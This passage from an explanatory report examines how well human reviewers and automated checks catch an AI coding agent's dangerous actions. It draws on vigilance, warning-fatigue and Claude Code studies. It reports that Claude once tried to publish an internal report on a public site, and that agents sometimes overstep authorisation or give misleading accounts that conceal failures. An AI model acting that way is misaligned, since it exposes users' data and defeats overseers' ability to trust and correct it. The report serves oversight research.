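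If the effect does carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system improves. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs. If 500 are wrong and the reviewer misses 7% of the errors, 35 get through. If the system improves so that only ten are wrong and she misses 30%, three get through. The improvement is still well worth having, but the reviewer now catches only 70% of the errors, down from 93%.

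### Warnings that look alike

Habituation, which means responding less and less to something that keeps recurring, can happen very fast with computer warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. It also describes brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped the second time people saw a warning. This suggests that habituation is partly automatic, so users may stop reading a warning without deciding to ignore it.

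The best-known field evidence comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. People ignored the warnings much less often than earlier laboratory studies had led experts to expect. In the standard versions of the two browsers, they clicked through only 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. The exception was Chrome's warning that it could not confirm a site's identity, which people clicked through 70% of the time.

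Chrome gave one of three main reasons for that warning, and people were most dismissive of the commonest one.

| Reason given | Share of warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half of the click-throughs came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer of the site's certificate | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Certificate belongs to another address | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate has expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

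Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but they compared different warnings at one time and did not follow the same people as they saw one warning repeatedly. An expired certificate might alarm people because the site worked the day before, while a site with an unknown issuer has always produced the warning.

People may also have been responding sensibly to how often each warning was right. The list of malicious sites behind the first group of warnings was almost never wrong, and people mostly obeyed those warnings. Identity warnings often come from harmless sites that are badly configured. Earlier research cited by Akhawe and Felt found false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used certificates. People who click through many false warnings correctly learn that such warnings are often wrong, but acting on that lesson will hurt them if the next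 warning is real.

### Too many alerts at once

Even a fresh, alert reviewer can also fail if she has too much to check in the time available. Doctors face this when prescribing software warns them about every possible drug interaction, as do analysts who watch company networks for intruders. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) cites Tariq and colleagues' 2025 survey of alert fatigue among such analysts.

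With a single display, detection typically began to decline after five or ten minutes. When Jerison asked people in an old experiment to monitor three displays at once, the decline was visible from the first signal, which suggests that overload brings it on sooner. But Adams and his associates gave people between six and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

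In both cases performance was poor early on, which may be the best way to recognise overload. An overloaded reviewer may never do well, unlike a tired or habituated one, who starts well and gets worse. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled along with the workload at the software company that He and colleagues followed, which looks like a case of overload.

### The parole judges

"Decision fatigue" is the bolder idea that making decisions uses up a mental resource, so that people fall back on the easiest option until they have rested or eaten. The most famous evidence is Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and nearly zero by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal break.

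Critics soon found other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner later showed by simulation that a judge could produce part of the pattern just by planning her time sensibly. Granting parole took longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoided starting a long case shortly before a break would end most sessions with refusals.

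The theory behind the study, that self-control runs down with use, has also been challenged. In 2016, 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants between them repeated a standard test of the theory and found an effect close to zero. Long sessions may still impair judgement, but the parole figures are weak support for a rule about how many decisions a reviewer can make before a break. The figures also cover only how often judges said yes, so they don't show how often the judges were wrong.

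### One dangerous request among many

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that automated checking would become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study, and it asked their permission for its actions as usual. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

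The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Early in a session they caught about 17%, but those who had already answered 50 or more requests caught about 5%.

Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. The check blocked 937 of them (89%) and did equally well however long the session had lasted. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

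| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. The commands that were hard for the check were apparently hard for people too, which weakens the case for relying on a person to catch what the check misses.

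Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results support a decision it was announcing at the time. It has not reported how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked during the study, which makes the 89% hard to interpret, although its other tests suggest that the check seldom blocks harmless actions.

The testers probably did worse than they would at work, because they had no stake in the code. Someone who knows she is in a test environment could reasonably approve a command that deletes a database nobody will miss, but she might stop and read the same command in her own company's systems. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Real accidents can look more ordinary, as when an agent told to tidy up old code branches deletes the shared copies as well as the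 local ones.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned testers to see the dangerous command early or late, so the two groups may differ in other ways, as with the parole cases. A tester who approves everything without reading will get through 50 requests sooner than one who studies each, so the late group may contain more people who were careless from the start. Tasks that produce more requests may also produce more confusing ones. Anthropic also does not give the number of testers at either stage. If 100 people had reached the late stage, 5% would be five people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

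Even so, the early figure is more striking. Testers who had seen few requests caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so most of the failure came before a long session could tire them. Manual approval would have looked hardly better if detection had stayed at that rate all session.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Outside the study, only approval rates are available. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. People may have been paying less attention, but the rise could also have occurred because the agent had become better at proposing sensible actions or because fussier users had changed their settings.

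Approval rates also depend on which requests the software counts. Akhawe and Felt give an example from browsers in which the same behaviour produces two different rates. A user gets warnings on two websites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so she would have clicked through nine of ten warnings. Firefox remembered her choice after the first visit, so she would have clicked through one of two.

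Claude Code users can make similar exceptions by writing rules that let some shell commands run without a permission request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. So for many people, review seems to decay over months as well as within a session, and it ends when they turn off the requests.

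A company that watches approval rates would also learn little about whether users catch dangerous actions. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the approval rates of a user who always catches it and one who never does will differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### Which explanation fits the testers

Habituation fits the decline well because permission requests look much alike, most are harmless, and the researchers changed only the wording of one. Habituation might also explain the low starting point. If attention to a message can collapse within three exposures, testers could have stopped reading before the early measurements were over. Professional testers may also have already picked up the habit of not reading requests from similar tools.

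The rarity of dangerous requests fits the results about as well. Each session contained one planted danger, so a tester who met it after 50 requests had probably seen only safe ones until then. This gave her good evidence that the requests were safe, and people who expect no target tend to stop searching early.

The vigilance decrement is a weaker explanation for the testers' decline. In the three laboratory curves, detection rates fell by about 10% to 30% of their initial level, while the testers' rate fell by about 70%. The testers also had to respond to every request, which should have kept them from losing attention entirely. But sessions with more requests presumably lasted longer, and the published figures don't separate the effect of the number of requests from the effect of time.

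Overload is hard to assess without knowing how long testers spent on each request. Every request waited for an answer, so testers never had to skip one. But they also had coding work to finish, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that people pay the least attention to automation when other tasks compete for it. That could help explain why detection was poor from the start, but it would explain the decline only if the coding work became more pressing during the session.

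Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Long watches | Minutes in the session | Number of requests |
| Rare errors | Share of requests that are dangerous | Number and appearance of requests |
| Habituation | How alike the requests look | Share that are dangerous |
| Overload | How fast requests arrive, and what other work is waiting | Length of the session |

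If Anthropic recorded the share of harmless requests that its testers rejected, it could use that to help explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Suppose that testers rejected 3% of harmless requests early in a session, the same share as ordinary users. With 17% of dangerous commands caught, their sensitivity would be about 0.9, which is poor. If late testers still rejected 3% of harmless requests while catching 5% of dangerous ones, their sensitivity would have dropped to about 0.2, close to guessing, which would suggest that they had stopped reading. If they rejected only 0.5% of harmless requests, their sensitivity would still be about 0.9 and they would only have become more willing to approve requests. That would point towards the rarity of dangerous commands, or something like it, as the cause.

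### A reviewer with limited capacity

If each request makes a reviewer a little worse at judging the next, sending her more of them could make a system less safe. Turan explores this with a simple model. A language model gives each action a risk score, and software escalates actions above some threshold to a person and allows the rest. The person's reliability r, which is the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on how many actions she has already reviewed (the load) and on how many she can review before she starts to slip (the capacity):

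r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action until her load passes 25. After that, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each additional action. It is 60% at a load of 45 and stays at 20% from 65 onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to include many hard cases. He labelled 83 of the actions too risky to run without approval.

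| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones through. Escalating only 64% lets about 35 through. The software then allows some dangerous actions that nobody reviews, but the reviewer reaches more of the others while still fresh, and the extra ones she catches outnumber those the software misses.

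Turan says he assumed this curve and did not measure it. Because he built the model so that the reviewer gets worse as her load grows, it is unsurprising that a lighter load can help her. The model also has no breaks, so she never recovers. It treats all 83 actions as dangerous, although he thought only 31 should be blocked outright and the other 52 just needed someone's approval. When he had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

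The result also depends on the software choosing what to escalate better than chance. If it chose at random, the reviewer in this model would do best by seeing everything, because even at her worst she stops one dangerous action in five, while all those the software allows go ahead. Escalating less helps only when the actions left out are mostly harmless. An organisation that cut its approval requests by 36% without ranking them well could easily let more dangerous actions through.

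The model also overestimates how well people review. Turan acknowledges that real people make mistakes even when fresh, so real losses would be higher than his model predicts. They could be much higher, because his exhausted reviewer still stops 20% of dangerous actions, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions.

With numbers closer to theirs, a lighter load still helps, but not much. Suppose a user catches 17% of dangerous requests among her first 50 each day and 5% after that, and an agent sends her 200 requests a day, four of them dangerous and evenly spread. On average, she will catch 0.32 of the four. If a filter sends her only 50 requests, including three of the dangerous ones, she will catch 0.51. Dangerous requests will also make up 6% of what she sees instead of 2%, which might make her more alert to them. But unless that effect is large, more than three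 of the four will still get through.

Turan proposes studying real reviewers to replace the assumed curve with a measured one. Anthropic could provide a rough curve by publishing its testers' detection rate at each stage of a session, along with the number of testers each rate is based on. Placing the dangerous request at a random point in the session would give a better curve, because careless testers would be no more likely than careful ones to encounter it late.

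## Which changes to the reviewer's task help

Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so reviewers who were sent fewer requests would still miss most of the dangerous ones. Employers and designers can also change the task itself by having the reviewer judge whole plans instead of single steps, making her think before she sees the AI's answer, testing her with planted errors, limiting her hours, or giving her output that takes less time to check. Researchers have tested some of these changes much better than others, and all of them have drawbacks.

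### Plans instead of single steps

Claude Code can write out a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users probably check plans more closely because a plan arrives once, at the start, and they can judge it against what they want. A developer who asked for a faster login page can see that a plan to rebuild the user database isn't what she had in mind. When she is asked to approve a single shell command, she has to judge whether a technical step is safe, usually while she is busy with something else, and she may first have to work out what the command does.

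The rejection rate doesn't show that users catch more errors, though, because people also reject plans over taste. Suppose ten in every 100 plans contain a serious flaw, and users who can't spot flaws reject 39 of the 100 purely for reasons of style. They will reject about four of the flawed plans by chance. That is a detection rate of 39%, nearly three times what Anthropic's testers managed with single commands. After a rejection, the agent will write a new plan, which may have the same flaw. To learn whether people judge plans better, a company would have to plant flaws in some of them and count how often users reject flawed and sound plans.

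Reviewing an agent's plan can catch a misunderstanding of the job, but another check is needed for what the agent improvises later. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, until the automated check stopped it. A reviewer would have been right to approve a plan to upload the report to the internal drive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but this case shows that an agent can depart from its plan.

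### From approving to watching

Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code accounts opened after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

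Anthropic sees this mainly as a change of strategy: users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It says the extra interruptions may also reflect better instincts about when to step in. The news site The Decoder was less impressed, noting in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

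The rise from 5% to 9% is weak evidence of skill because it could have other causes. If experienced users' turns last nearly twice as long, they would interrupt nearly twice as many turns without watching any more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks, and they may have differed from other users from the start. To reach 750 sessions in the five months before the report came out, a user had to average about five a day, so the figures for the most experienced users describe very heavy users, not what a typical beginner becomes.

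Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to go on alone. If that mix is the same for everyone, interruptions to supply context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

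Reviewers can also interrupt less because less is going wrong. This presumably happened among Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Users who stop approving each step may lose little, because testers caught few dangerous commands that way. However, a person who watches the agent instead may step in only after the damage is done. That matters less if she can undo the damage, and Claude rated only 0.8% of agent actions on Anthropic's public API as irreversible. Long runs are a bigger worry. By early January 2026, the longest 1 in 1,000 turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and in most vigilance experiments detection had fallen well before the 45-minute mark.

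On the same public interface, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when they did not. The drop may not be due to carelessness, since approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but it leaves people less involved in the work that is hardest to get right.

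For software, the change looks more like sensible adaptation than a lapse, because developers can test the result before they release it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take a different form, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The housing manager, for example, can't test her report by running it. Even for software, confirming that the change is sensible would require comparing how often users interrupt turns that are going wrong with how often they interrupt turns that are going well.

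### Thinking before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form a view of her own. Designers can prevent this with "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people before they accept an answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swapped it for something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

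Some people saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. The figures for meals where the AI was right are rough estimates calculated from the other published averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
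|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, it more than tripled the share of correct picks, but people without any AI still did much better. Seeing a wrong suggestion at once lowered people's share of correct picks by 41 percentage points, and forcing reduced that drop by 19 points.

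It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which is why the totals for all meals are nearly the same. This drop could be chance, but some loss would be unsurprising, since people who think for themselves will sometimes reject good advice. On these figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. With a system that is right 97% of the time, like the bank's, forcing would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did eight or nine times as much harm as departing from a right one.

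The results only partly support the point Buçinca and colleagues emphasise, that people disliked the designs that helped them most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), and those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were only slightly lower with forcing, and the differences could be due to chance. People also preferred either kind of help to none. A company might lose fewer customers over forcing than it fears, though a 15-minute study can't show how people would feel after using it for a month.

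Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. In a test by Bo and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, but they still often followed it when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show how much answering first helped. Hiding the final answer made people rely more on themselves but also take significantly longer.

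Forcing also needs time to work. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or never. People who started without the chatbot wrote better essays than those who had it from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had 10.

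The researchers scored the essays mainly on the arguments people drew from the documents and didn't count the chatbot errors they caught, so the result applies only indirectly to reviewers. Still, it suggests that a think-first rule would suit a loan officer with half an hour per file much better than a manager with five minutes. People's ratings of their own thinking barely differed between the groups, so they may not notice which arrangement helps them.

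Another kind of forcing is to ask reviewers questions about an agent's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft it led to. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps). Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan, and a second had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

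People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Users still thought the "what if" question was more helpful than looking for assumptions.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to reconcile with the first. It reverses the order of the four groups for accuracy, with the assumptions group significantly worse than the group with no question. It also shows people as more accurate on tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw figures show them as less accurate. Both reversals could have happened if the analysis accidentally predicted mistakes instead of correct verdicts. In that case, the assumptions group actually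 did much better than the group with no question. This is only a guess, and until someone rechecks the analysis, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the assumptions question.

Some reviewers could use forcing to decide which cases to check. Suppose the loan officer judges 1,000 applications before he sees the system's recommendations. With the same accuracy as before (80% for him, 97% for the system), they will disagree on 218 applications, and the system will be wrong on 24 of them. He can then recheck those 218 files, where one in nine contains a system error, instead of searching all 1,000 for 30 errors. He will miss only the six errors where he made the same mistake as the system. But he first has to do the whole job himself, which the bank bought the system to avoid. The bank would probably ask him to do this only for large loans or a random sample.

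### Planted errors

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so an employer can help by adding some deliberately. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that American officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that the principle is older, quoting Broadbent's 1964 comments on radar operators and industrial inspectors.

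Planted images should help by making threats less rare and by giving screeners feedback, which real bags almost never provide. They also let the employer measure the detection rate, because it knows where the planted threats are. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

Good scores on planted images don't establish that screeners find more real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airports have used the images mainly for training and monitoring, and tests in the laboratory whether they also help people find rare targets. Two of its questions matter a good deal for AI: whether the benefit extends to targets that don't look like the planted ones, and whether it depends on the feedback. If people learn to recognise only what the employer plants, reviewers who are tested with planted examples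 of deleted databases could become good at spotting those and still miss leaked passwords.

Fake threats must also look real. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) warns that the method fails if screeners can recognise an inserted image by flaws in the picture. Planting false claims in AI outputs has a similar problem. The planted claims might be cruder or more fluent than the AI's own mistakes, and reviewers would learn to tell the difference.

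Permission requests seem well suited to planted errors, since Anthropic's study showed that software can swap the text of a request without running the dangerous command. If a user gets 200 requests a day, four of them dangerous, adding 18 planted ones would raise the share of dangerous requests from 2% to about 10%. At 30 seconds each, the planted requests would take her nine minutes a day. After a month, her employer would have about 360 results, enough to estimate her detection rate to within about five percentage points.

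The drawbacks go beyond those nine minutes. Bursts of frequent targets made people in Wolfe's experiments raise more false alarms. A user who starts blocking harmless commands may lose patience and turn the requests off. She might also dismiss a real danger as another test, unless the software tells her right after each decision whether the command was a test.

Planting errors in a report is riskier. If the manager's tool inserted a false figure and she missed it, the tool would have to alert her to it before the meeting. If the tool crashed or she closed her laptop first, she would be left with an error that the AI hadn't made. It would be safer to plant errors in practice reports, or in a queue where nothing goes out until the software has removed them. The loan officer's files could work this way.

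### Hours, rotation and practice

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. The doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer shifts more practical. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study that measured how well screeners detected planted images at work. When the workload was high, their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, at first by only 2% and then faster. The newsletter adds that breaks generally help in tasks that demand attention.

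For people who approve an agent's actions, breaks can only restore the performance they lose over a long session. If the user with 200 requests rested after every 50 and came back fully fresh each time, she would catch 17% of dangerous requests throughout the day. That would more than double the number she catches on average, from 0.32 to 0.68 of the four, but more than three would still get through.

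Rotating people is also harder when they review agents than when they screen bags. A screener can take over at any moment because each bag is separate from the last. An agent's sixtieth request may make sense only to someone who knows the plan and the 59 steps before it. If an organisation rotates its reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, someone who takes over halfway through a task will be fresher but will know less. It would be better to change reviewers between tasks than during them.

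Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to train people to recognise signs of fatigue and to preserve their skill at the underlying work. The loan officer could preserve his by handling some applications without the system. The evidence for such practice is mostly the general finding that people lose skills they don't use, so it is hard to say how much practice he would need.

Practice could also be expensive if the bank acted on his unaided decisions, because he would make about 20 mistakes in every 100 applications instead of the system's three. The bank can avoid most of these extra mistakes by showing him the recommendation after he has decided and letting him change his mind. This is the same routine as forced deliberation on a sample of files, so he would practise while the bank learned where he and the system disagree.

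### Output that is easier to check

The remedies so far require more work from the reviewer, but an AI tool could also write for a reader who has little time. The manager's tool could give her five claims instead of 20, starting with the most consequential, and put the supporting passage next to each. It could then state plainly what it hadn't checked, such as whether the outdoor units would meet local noise limits.

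The CSIRO experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect. If she matched the people who saw passages, she would take 33 seconds per claim, or under three minutes for all five, and have a detection rate of 81%. The comparison below assumes that 10% of claims are wrong in either version.

| | 20 claims, six checked at random | Five claims with passages, all checked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 min 35 s | 2 min 45 s |
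| Wrong claims in the report | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong claims caught | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| Wrong claims taken into the meeting | 1.56 | 0.1 |

She catches about the same number of errors either way. The short report does better because it contains fewer errors and she has time to check all of it. She would also wrongly reject about 0.7 correct claims, which matters more when there are only five, but she has two minutes left to recheck those.

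These figures assume that the people at the meeting don't need the other 15 claims. A shorter report leaves out more, and the tool has to select the claims that matter most. The manager could help by specifying what the meeting has to decide. The tool could keep the remaining claims in an appendix, marked as unchecked, for her to consult if a question came up.

A list of what the AI didn't check would work like the specific warnings that Cabrera and colleagues tested, and tell the reviewer when to call an engineer. But the list is another AI output and may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, including reports that conceal failures. Software could instead produce part of the list from a log of the agent's tool calls. The log would show which cited pages the agent never opened and which tests it never ran, but not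 whether it understood the pages it opened.

Developers can also train models to involve people at useful moments. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops itself, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to ask for approval (11%). As with a plan, the user can judge a choice between approaches from what she knows about her own aims. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

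A fair test of output written for checking would give people five minutes with either a long report or a short one, both drawn from the same material and containing the same planted errors. The test should count the errors and important omissions that affect people's decisions, and the correct claims they reject. People's preferences would be a poor substitute for these counts because they may well choose the longer report, which is harder to check.

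## Whether machines can take over the routine checks

Even a report written to be checked takes the manager nearly three minutes to check, and a coding agent may send its user 200 permission requests a day. Software can take on some of this work by screening outputs, settling most of them and passing a few to a person. It can also assist a person who still judges every output, by pointing out possible flaws or presenting arguments for an answer. Screening saves much more time, but the person never sees the errors that the software misses. With assistance she might still catch them, but she has to spend time on every output and may just adopt the software's suggestions.

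### What an automatic check misses

In March 2026 Anthropic published test results for the automatic check in Claude Code. The check let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

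Suppose ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the check would stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. These false alarms do the user little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find that one in six was dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, which should make her more alert.

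The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the check might do worse on those. The 17% also can't be compared with a human miss rate, because people had already caught some of the 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Users know what they meant, so they could often have settled that question easily.

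Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement for people who had turned permission requests off, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. On these figures, relying on the check is worse only for a user who would have caught more than 83% of dangerous actions herself. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6%, but of a different set of commands, which had been planted. For high-stakes infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

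Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that attacked it with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed them to find failures, so neither figure measures the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each one for how bad any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database, compared with 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

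This comparison is observational, because users chose how to run their sessions. Some people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic had advised. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people and the check were equally good at stopping it. The bias could also make manual approval look better, since an agent that works alone for hours has more chances to do damage.

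Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe methods appear different. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions each way, and 12 in each group contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 of the manual sessions and 500 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones, the same percentages Anthropic found.

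The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic does not give the number in each group. But the result is in the same direction as that of the experiment with paid testers, which makes it more believable. Anthropic could get a much firmer answer by randomly assigning willing users to one method or the other.

### The spread of automatic approval

Automatic checking became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. People who had already chosen a different setting kept it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud platforms still had to turn it on, although Anthropic planned to change this the following month. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also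 has an automatic review mode.

The October change probably brings automatic approval to many people who don't write software. But the safety figures Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code, where users can often undo a bad change. They are weak evidence of how well a check would work if the housing manager's assistant tried to email a contractor or cancel an order.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

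Screening can also use the AI checker's confidence to decide what a person sees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker and several online workers judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI checker only 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

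The gain was small partly because workers never checked many of the AI's mistakes. The published figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 low-confidence sentences that went to workers, and the AI had high confidence in its answers on the other 125. Even if the workers had judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

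Jain and colleagues then tried different ways of helping the workers with the doubtful sentences. Showing them the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. This fits the CSIRO experiment, in which AI explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

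*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 items about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper treats this as overreliance because people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not, but their accuracy on those items was not measurably lower than that of people without help.

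### Critics that look for flaws

When a machine assists rather than screens, the person sees every output along with the machine's comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study at OpenAI, was an early test. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code, and paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The critic caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

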